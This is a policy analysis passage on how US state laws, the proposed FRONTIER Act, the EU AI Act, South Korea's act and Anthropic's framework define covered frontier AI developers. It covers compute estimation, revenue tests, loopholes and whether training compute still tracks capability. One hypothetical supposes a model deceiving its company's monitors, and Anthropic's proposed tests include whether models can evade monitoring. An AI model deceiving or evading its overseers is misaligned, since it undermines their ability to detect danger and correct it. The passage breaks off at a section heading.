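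Spending on AI R&D is closer to the activity that worries legislators, and it can identify a well-funded laboratory before it has any customers. But it is hard to decide which spending to include. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. A developer just below the $1 billion threshold could therefore cross it by spending more on safety. This is a minor flaw with a threshold that high, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists avoiding such disincentives among the aims of a good accounting standard.

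Of the possible criteria, a model's tested capability is the most closely tied to the danger it poses. A regulator could cover any model that scores above a set level at finding software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues find this approach promising, along with thresholds based on a model's effects in use, but they ask which tests are trustworthy enough to carry legal consequences. Developers would also have a reason to avoid tests that might bring them under the rule. A law could also count users, as the EU's Digital Services Act does when it puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User counts work less well for AI models that anyone can download and run privately, because the developer may not know how many people use them.

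Outside verification matters because companies usually decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools left that decision to employers, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a warning that such a rule can lead to widespread "null compliance", in which hardly anyone acknowledges being covered. New York State and Illinois will reduce that problem for frontier AI by publishing a list of the large developers that have registered, so that competitors and journalists can notice a missing name. SB 53 does not create such a list.

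### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good first estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

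Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26, the developer could train the same model on about 167 trillion tokens, or a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion per token would need only 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens.

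The other method estimates computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity that does useful work. Ten thousand chips that could reach 10^26 operations in 116 days at full capacity would take about 290 days at 40%. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can make this estimate without knowing the model's design.

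A threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations refers to the total used in training, whether training takes a month or a year. Legal summaries often misstate this total as a speed. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* and CSIS both describe compute thresholds in floating-point operations "per second".

The formula covers the main training run but leaves out some of the work that follows. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may generate huge numbers of trial answers before it learns from any of them. SB 53 counts this work but does not specify whether to include failed experiments or the compute another model used to write artificial training text. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, raises the same question, since the smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Bommasani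 and colleagues say that both artificial data and distillation complicate compute accounting.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, a figure reported in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced the definition with California's and removed the special test for distilled models.

### Requiring both tests or either one

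SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies that pass both a revenue test and a compute test. The revenue test exempts small laboratories from those duties, and the compute test exempts large companies that do not train frontier models. Because a company must pass both, each test can only narrow coverage, whereas each could only widen it if passing either were enough. Requiring both also means that a company can avoid the full duties by falling short on either measure.

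Anthropic's June 2026 framework uses both computing power and company finances to decide who is covered. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual AI R&D spending.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to meet all three tests: a model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, with the money counted over three years. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin described coverage as tied to "substantial AI research and development investments". This is accurate but incomplete, because a developer that invested heavily would also have to meet the revenue test.

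Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute alone and suggested that it may work best as an easy first filter for companies that deserve closer scrutiny. SB 53 follows the first part of this advice more closely than the second. It filters companies by compute and then by revenue, which indicates whether a company can afford the duties but not whether its model is dangerous.

### The current definitions

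The three state laws share almost the same definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's late switch from a compute-based definition to a revenue test narrowed the group of large developers. The final text from the New York State Senate applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

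South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The science ministry set the compute threshold for "high-performance AI" in a decree under the act. Operators of such systems may have to plan for risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report what they have done, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). To trigger these duties, a system must also represent state-of-the-art technology, according to ZwillGen, and the law firm Baker Botts describes further risk-based criteria in a draft of the detailed rules.

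| Regime | Compute | Other tests for the full duties | Period and affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year, with affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year, with affiliates |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year, with affiliates |
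| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 by default | None; regulators can also designate models below the line | No test of company size |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and risk criteria | No test of company size |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months, with affiliates |
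| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months, with affiliates |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million or AI R&D spending over $1 billion | Annual; affiliates not mentioned |

The dollar figures differ more than they appear to because the FRONTIER Act's amounts cover three years. Its $50 million in revenue averages about $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million. Its $1 billion in spending averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Anthropic's framework. Only the bill's top tier, which averages about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending, would exclude most companies that count as large in California.

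The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count all of a company's revenue, whether from AI or advertising. Anthropic counts only revenue derived from AI. This is fairer to a conglomerate with a small AI business, but it requires someone to decide how much of the revenue from an office-software subscription, for example, comes from its AI features.

The European test is the most flexible. Bommasani and colleagues describe 10^25 operations as the default criterion for a model with systemic risk. Regulators may also consider a model's parameter count, dataset size, training cost and energy use, test results, and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model that the numerical tests miss. This makes it easier to cover a powerful model trained cheaply, but leaves its developer less certain whether the law applies.

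### Affiliates and look-back periods

The state laws add together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it. Otherwise, a large company could evade a revenue-based rule by putting its AI laboratory in a separate subsidiary with few sales. A small laboratory with a high-revenue parent therefore counts as a large developer. An investor's revenue is not included unless the investor controls the laboratory, although SB 53 does not define how much influence amounts to control.

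The FRONTIER Act's definition probably contains a drafting mistake. California's definition covers control exercised "directly or indirectly", while the federal bill's refers only to control through an intermediary. Read literally, the bill would leave out the most obvious case, a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. Congress could correct this with one word.

The look-back period determines how quickly a growing company takes on new duties. Under the state laws, a developer whose revenue passes $500 million in February 2027 does not count as large until January 2028, because the laws consider only the previous calendar year's revenue. The delay gives the developer time to prepare, but it could release several models in the meantime with only the lighter duties. If its revenue for a later calendar year is below $500 million, it leaves the category the following January.

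The FRONTIER Act would test whether each company counts as a large developer on the first day of every month, using its total over the previous 36 months. A company that newly qualifies would generally have 90 days to publish its safety framework. The monthly test would identify fast-growing companies sooner than California's does, and the three-year total would keep a company classified as large after one bad year.

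### Four companies under each regime

Four invented companies show how much these differences matter. Suppose that each offers its model in every jurisdiction, and that none has affiliates.

- The established laboratory has $2 billion in annual revenue, all from AI, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- The pre-revenue laboratory has no sales, spends $2 billion a year on AI R&D, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
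- The startup has $30 million in annual revenue and has lightly fine-tuned another company's open-weight model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.
- The software firm has $5 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Regime | Established laboratory | Pre-revenue laboratory | Startup | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Full duties | Lighter duties | None | None |
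| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | No systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Passes the compute test | Passes the compute test | Probably no safety duties | No safety duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Large-developer duties if it has spent $1 billion | Lightest tier | None | None |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Covered | Covered through its R&D spending | Not covered | Depends on its AI revenue and R&D |

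Every regime applies to the established laboratory in some way. Its tier under the FRONTIER Act depends on its past revenue and AI spending. If it has earned $2 billion in each of the past three years, it passes the $5 billion revenue test for the top tier, but it would also need to have spent $10 billion on AI development. In South Korea, it would still have to meet the criteria on technology and risk. According to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, a repost of a news report, officials believed when the act took effect that no existing model met those criteria.

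A revenue test can miss a developer like the pre-revenue laboratory. In California, the laboratory has only the lighter duties, so it needs no safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require somewhat more. According to the sponsors' guide, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer's transparency report would include risk assessments, and emergency orders could stop any frontier developer from using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But the laboratory would not need a framework or an annual audit until its sales over three years passed $50 million, even though it spends six times as much on research as the bill's threshold implies for an average year.

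The startup has no duties under SB 53 because it is not a frontier developer, even though its model counts as a frontier model. Under the act's definitions, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier model's computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The startup's version therefore qualifies almost entirely because of work done by someone else. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the startup has used only a tiny fraction of that itself.

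New York uses the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is slightly less explicit. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the FRONTIER Act has a similar phrase. A lawyer could argue that those specifications include the original developer's work. The more likely reading still exempts the startup, and Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the law is not aimed at tools that most businesses build or customise in-house.

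The wording that exempts the startup can also exempt a company that modifies the model much more heavily. A company could add 9 × 10^25 operations of its own training to that open-weight model and produce a substantially different frontier model. It would still not be a frontier developer in California, because its own training falls short of 10^26 operations. The original developer has duties for the model it released, but nobody would have to publish a transparency report on the new one.

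Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Light fine-tuning uses far less. South Korea distinguishes AI developers from deployers, who offer products based on a developer's AI, according to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm. The startup looks more like a deployer, although fine-tuning makes this less clear.

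The software firm's revenue is ten times California's threshold, but the firm has no duties there because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The EU covers the firm because the model was trained with more than 10^25. Under Anthropic's proposal, coverage depends on whether the firm earns more than $500 million from AI and whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D, neither of which can be determined from its total revenue.

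### Who can change the numbers

Any fixed threshold will become outdated. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold isn't adjusted for inflation, so at 3% a year it would lose about a quarter of its real value in a decade and gradually cover smaller companies. Anthropic's proposed revenue threshold would rise with inflation. The compute threshold is harder to keep current because cheaper computing pushes more developers over it, while more efficient training lets a developer build a given model with fewer operations. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend a procedure for changing the threshold's value or replacing the measure itself.

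California reviews its definitions annually, but the legislature decides whether to change them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first should cover models at the frontier, the second developers at the frontier, and the third developers with ample resources. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026 for its first report.

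The law requires the department to take into account the three practical considerations from the California report: how early a person can know whether a definition applies, how complicated the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. The department must also follow a federal definition if there is one and it fits the purposes of SB 53. The agencies in New York and Illinois will include any recommended changes in yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. In all three states the numbers are in the statute, so legislators have to vote on any change.

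Regulators elsewhere can act faster. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds through secondary legislation, and South Korea's government set its compute figure by decree. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against giving the agency too much discretion.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and changes could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The ban on lowering thresholds conflicts with the bill's requirement that the official set each one to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. If those advances made a dangerous model possible with 5 × 10^25 operations,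 the official would need to lower the compute threshold but couldn't do so unless Congress passed another law.

The one-way rule protects companies from an agency that might extend its own reach. It also fits recent limits on federal agencies, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses. American courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency that wants to cover smaller models will therefore have a much stronger legal position if its statute expressly allows it. The FRONTIER Act only authorizes the agency to narrow coverage.

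### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these regimes first identify a model and then the developer that trained it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses, the two options usually debated. Dean Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

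Much of what transparency laws require already concerns the company as a whole. Protecting model weights, handling whistleblowers and controlling internal use are continuing duties that a developer cannot perform one model at a time. A law aimed only at uses, such as hiring or lending, would not cover these duties. A company-based rule would also avoid many disputes about distillation, fine-tuning and which computing operations to count. It could apply before a dangerous model exists, and it would still apply if the company built one with little compute.

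The rule would still need a threshold, and how well it worked would depend on the one chosen. A revenue threshold would exempt the laboratory that has no revenue yet. A threshold based on AI R&D spending would cover it, and would partly answer Bommasani and colleagues' objection that ordinary measures of company size do not distinguish an AI developer from any other large business. But spending alone could also cover a carmaker that invests $1 billion a year in self-driving software and has never trained a general-purpose model. Legislators could exclude the carmaker by requiring some involvement with frontier models, but they would then have to define a frontier model again.

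A small company with an unusually dangerous model would also remain exempt, however carefully legislators defined spending. Company-based coverage therefore works best when dangerous models take large resources to build, and it weakens as capable models become cheaper to build or copy. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework all combine a compute test for the activity with a financial test for the company. Dropping the compute test would end the software firm's exemption in California, since its revenue is ten times the threshold, but would not bring the pre-revenue laboratory under the full duties.

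## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

The American rules all start from the number of operations used to train a model, so they cover the right models only if that number still tracks what a model can do. President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, when training compute and capability were strongly linked. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below the threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier.

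### The original case for counting operations

The argument for compute starts from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues set out an influential set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a model's loss, a score that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text, and found a simple relation:

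loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more text. Small drops in loss have come with large gains in ability. A developer that knows its computing budget can roughly predict the loss before training begins.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter and to base further decisions on closer study of the model.

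Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argued that a compute threshold would also spare startups the cost of testing. It addressed "anticipated" risks, which no model yet posed but a future one might, such as serious help with a biological weapon. Because leading models tended to arrive in waves of similar ability and compute, a regulator could set the threshold between the current wave and the next, have every model above it tested, and raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous. Only a handful of rich companies would pay for testing. Without a threshold, the essay argued, regulators would have to demand expensive evaluations of every new model, which would be "a death knell for many startups".

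This reasoning assumes that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs and that only large companies can afford those runs. A compute threshold misses dangerous models if the first assumption is wrong, and covers small firms if the second is wrong.

### The objections of 2024

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, questioned whether bigger models are always better and whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concluded that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too fast, to support a fixed threshold. A training-compute threshold does not account for the many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy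 primer published the same month, cited growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, also argued that incentives would gradually weaken the link between training compute and capability. Startups, universities and Chinese companies under American export controls are short of chips, so they have good reason to find ways to train good models with fewer operations. A threshold gives the largest companies a reason to do the same.

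Transformer's essay and Heim and Koessler both called compute "an imperfect proxy for risk", but they disagreed about how quickly it would become less reliable and whether any substitute would cost less. At the end of 2024, defenders of compute thresholds still had evidence on their side. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 operations and none known to exceed 10^26. The American threshold of 10^26 was therefore just beyond the frontier at the time, as Transformer's essay had recommended.

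### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the most important evidence against a fixed compute threshold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the 2020 scaling paper's first author, published it on 4 December 2026 in reply to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that laboratories use loss to help decide when to slow down. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

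In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quoted the post as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and took the claim to describe Anthropic's frontier models in general. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the claim was narrower. It concerned most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so the most capable models may have used more.

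Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work done after the main training run. SB 53 counts those stages too, so without his clarification the figure would have been of little use in applying the law. The act does not specify how to treat artificial training text, so two careful counts could still put a model near the threshold on different sides of it.

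Nesov guessed that the top models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the next model down, Opus, were trained with fewer. His earlier estimates show how hard such guessing is. He had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure he considered a figure around four times lower. An auditor with a company's computing records could make a much more accurate estimate, which is what Heim and Koessler had in mind when they called compute verifiable. But no state law tasks an auditor with checking the count, and outsiders relying on public information can be wrong by enough to place a model on the wrong side of 10^26.

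Kaplan's figures cover only Anthropic, but Anthropic is one of the two or three leading developers. A filter meant to catch the most capable models has a serious gap if it misses most of a leading developer's annual output.

### What a line at 10^26 still covers

SB 53 covers a developer once it has one model above the compute threshold, and the act's definition of a frontier developer has no expiry date. Anthropic already publishes a framework under the act, and the disclosure gives it no obvious way to leave the act's coverage.

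Most of the specific duties, however, apply to frontier models. Suppose that a large company releases one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in January and a more capable one trained with 6 × 10^25 in September. The company must publish a transparency report on only the January model, and its safety framework has to cover only that model. If the September model deceived the company's monitors in a way that revealed a grave new danger, the company would not have to report a critical safety incident, because that clause applies only to frontier models. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also requires a frontier model to have played a part in the harm.

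So the law can cover the right company and miss its best model. The company would probably publish a system card for the September model anyway, as leading developers have generally done for major releases, but SB 53 would not require it to.

SB 53 narrows the gap by counting training compute cumulatively. If a company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates that each add 1.2 × 10^25, the third update brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, which passes the 10^26 threshold and makes it a frontier model. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both extend existing models this way. A company that trained each model from scratch at this scale would never reach the threshold.

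A company that has not yet trained a model with more than 10^26 operations can build very capable models, earn billions from them and have no duties under the rules. Once models below that threshold can be this capable, a developer close to it also has a reason to stop at 9 × 10^25.

### Why fewer operations now go further

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, a broad term for improvements in a model's design, its data and the way it learns. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year. If the rate holds, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations will take this many after *t* years:

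operations needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

The table also includes a cost, which assumes a constant price of $100 million per 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same two figures for its thresholds.

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |

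A fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it improves 216-fold in three years. A model trained in late 2026 with just under 10^26 operations would then match one that needed about 2 × 10^28 with the methods of late 2023, when Biden's order set the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the three-year gain would be 27-fold, which is still far from what the drafters had in mind.

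These figures probably exaggerate how fast a small laboratory can catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A gain measured at the frontier would shrink as a developer tried to reproduce the result with less compute, and the lower rows of the table would be too optimistic.

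The estimate of a yearly factor of six dates from before 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a calculation by METR that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen between four and ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in the finished models' measured capabilities has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. The yearly factor could now be close to six or well above it.

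Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then rewards it for good answers to problems. Kaplan's data, as Radar Digital summarises them, show how much the second stage can add. Anthropic's successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different text and the index scores came from different test settings.

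Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A computing operation used for reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than one used to train it to predict text, but SB 53 counts both equally.

A model can also use more computation when it answers a question, by reasoning at length or making many attempts and choosing the best. None of the American laws counts this computation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount at this stage can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26, though each answer would cost far more. The expense would deter most customers,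 but it would matter less to someone who needed only one dangerous answer, and a law about catastrophes has to account for that case.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a trained model reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten. They caution that all their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Multiplying these savings together could also overstate the total, because the yearly estimate of six may already include some of them.

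Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding a better way to train a model can take a great many experiments, and the compute used in them may never be counted in the training total of the model that benefits. A company's total compute may therefore be a better indicator of its place at the frontier than the compute used to train any one model. This would support a threshold based on a company's yearly research compute, which would exempt almost every startup. The main practical difficulty would be accounting, since companies would have to separate research from the enormous amount of computation they use to serve customers.

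### Lowering the line

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. The EU already uses 10^25, and Anthropic adopted it in its June 2026 framework, over the objections of David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026, which would toughen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026).

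Cutting the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, would probably bring many of the missed Claude models back under the law, although "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean less than 10^25 for some of them. But the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls sixfold a year, it drops from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in about 15 months, and if it falls threefold a year, in about 25 months. To keep the same capability covered, legislators would have to lower the threshold again roughly that often. In California, they could do so after the state's yearly review of its definitions, while under the FRONTIER Act every cut would require a new act of Congress.

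The effect on small developers depends on what else the test includes. At the price assumed in the table, a run of 10^25 operations costs $10 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. If AB 1 kept SB 53's two tiers, that startup would take on only the lighter duties. In the EU, it would have the full set of duties by default.

### A line that moves with the largest training run

Hooker suggested replacing fixed compute thresholds with ones that adjust as the field changes. One version would cover any model trained with more than, say, a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a company then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26.

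Small developers would benefit greatly from this rule, because the threshold would keep rising as the leaders spent more on training, without a new law. But a model trained with 10^26 operations would be covered in the first year and exempt in the second without having become any safer. One company could also exempt its rivals by training a much larger model.

Whether that is a defect depends on what legislators want the compute threshold to do, a question Transformer's essay raised and deliberately left open. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the aim is to spot a dangerous ability when it first appears, but fall as the ability takes less compute to achieve if the aim is to cover every model that has it. SB 53's reporting duties are closer to the first aim, since they exist largely to inform the government about new dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk fits the second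 better, because the deaths and dollar losses it specifies do not change as the frontier advances.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run also requires someone to know how large that run was. Companies rarely publish this figure, and if outsiders tend to guess too high, as Kaplan says they have for Claude, a threshold based on their guesses would also be too high. Developers would need to report their totals confidentially to an agency, which could then publish the threshold without naming the company that did the largest run.

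### Testing capability directly

If compute no longer tracks capability, a law could use a measure of capability instead. California's legislators tried this in a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote. The draft would also have covered any model expected to have "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators dropped the clause from the final bill.

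The clause would have covered smaller training runs over time, whereas a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a developer could match the 2024 standard with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, or $2.8 million at the table's price. By late 2026, a capability test fixed in 2024 could have covered startups that California legislators did not intend to regulate. Legislators could exclude them with a revenue test or by raising the standard every year, but either choice would again exempt some models with abilities that once seemed to warrant regulation.

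Transformer's objection about cost applies fully to specialist tests for biological or cyber dangers, but much less to ordinary benchmarks, which most developers run anyway to advertise their models. A law could use benchmark scores to decide which models need the expensive tests. Small developers could then learn cheaply that they were exempt, but only after training, which is too late for any duty concerning how they train.

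A developer near a benchmark threshold would have an incentive to test its model half-heartedly, and scores vary with how much computation a tester allows for each answer. Loss is harder to game in that way and is available as soon as the first stage of training ends, but it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might create its own safety problems. Radar Digital reports that, to pace frontier development, Anthropic would combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is doing to build its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal processes. That is a lot of testing and oversight just to determine which companies a law covers, and no startup could afford it.

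Small developers therefore have the most to lose if legislators abandon compute altogether. Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, argued about compute thresholds in June 2026. Achiam criticised them, and Shavit defended them as protection for smaller models. Shavit's point still holds after Kaplan's disclosure, because hardly any startup trains a model with 10^26 operations, and a startup can confirm from its computing budget that it is exempt. But every year the same threshold exempts increasingly capable models, whether or not they remain harmless.

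A law could combine the two measures by covering any model above a compute line, plus any model that matches the current leaders on agreed benchmarks and comes from a company above a revenue or spending threshold. A large company could not then exempt a leading model by stopping its training at 9 × 10^25 operations, and startups below the threshold would have no new tests to run.

### Closing the loopholes

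Some of the gaps in the compute thresholds come from how the rules are drafted. Pistillo and Villalobos studied four ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in the compute that the rules count, and proposed a correction for each. They wrote about the EU AI Act and Biden's executive order, since revoked, but most of the corrections would also fit the state laws.

They found that fine-tuning begins to improve a language model's general performance, by about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore propose counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of that compute. SB 53 doesn't cover a company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model of 2 × 10^26, even though the company has used 45% of the original compute, three times the proposed cutoff. If California treated anyone above the cutoff as a frontier developer, the law would cover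 this company and still exempt startups that do only light fine-tuning. SB 1047 had a similar rule, which covered a modified model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing its training, instead of training the larger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. With a 50% saving, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations from scratch might take 7.5 × 10^25. It would then fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the law counts the compute from both stages. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for the saving when calculating a model's total compute.

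One proposal for distilled models is to multiply the developer's training compute by up to ten, to account for the compute that distillation saves. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a model on a stronger one's outputs could then be treated as if it had used 1.2 × 10^26. Even with the full multiplier, a startup would have to use more than 10^25 operations of its own to exceed a threshold of 10^26, so most startups that distil models to save money would stay exempt. The multiplier is crude, though. A narrow customer-service model gains far less general ability from distillation than the rule assumes, and a developer that trains on text from the open web may not know how much of it another model wrote.

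The computation a model uses to answer questions is the hardest kind to count toward a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider it, but a developer cannot know in advance how long customers will run a model on each answer, and with an open-weight model it may never find out. A threshold that depended on customers' later choices would lose the early certainty that made compute an attractive measure. A more workable rule would leave the count unchanged and require covered developers to test their models with as much computation per answer as a determined user could afford. This would add no cost for exempt developers, but it would not address a small model that becomes dangerous only when someone runs it for a very long time.

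## How many developers are covered, and will startups be drawn in?

SB 53 does not create a list of covered developers, so outsiders have to infer which companies are covered from revenue figures, published safety frameworks and rough estimates of training compute. On that evidence, about five companies are subject to the full duties of SB 53 and will be subject to those of New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

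### The companies that probably qualify

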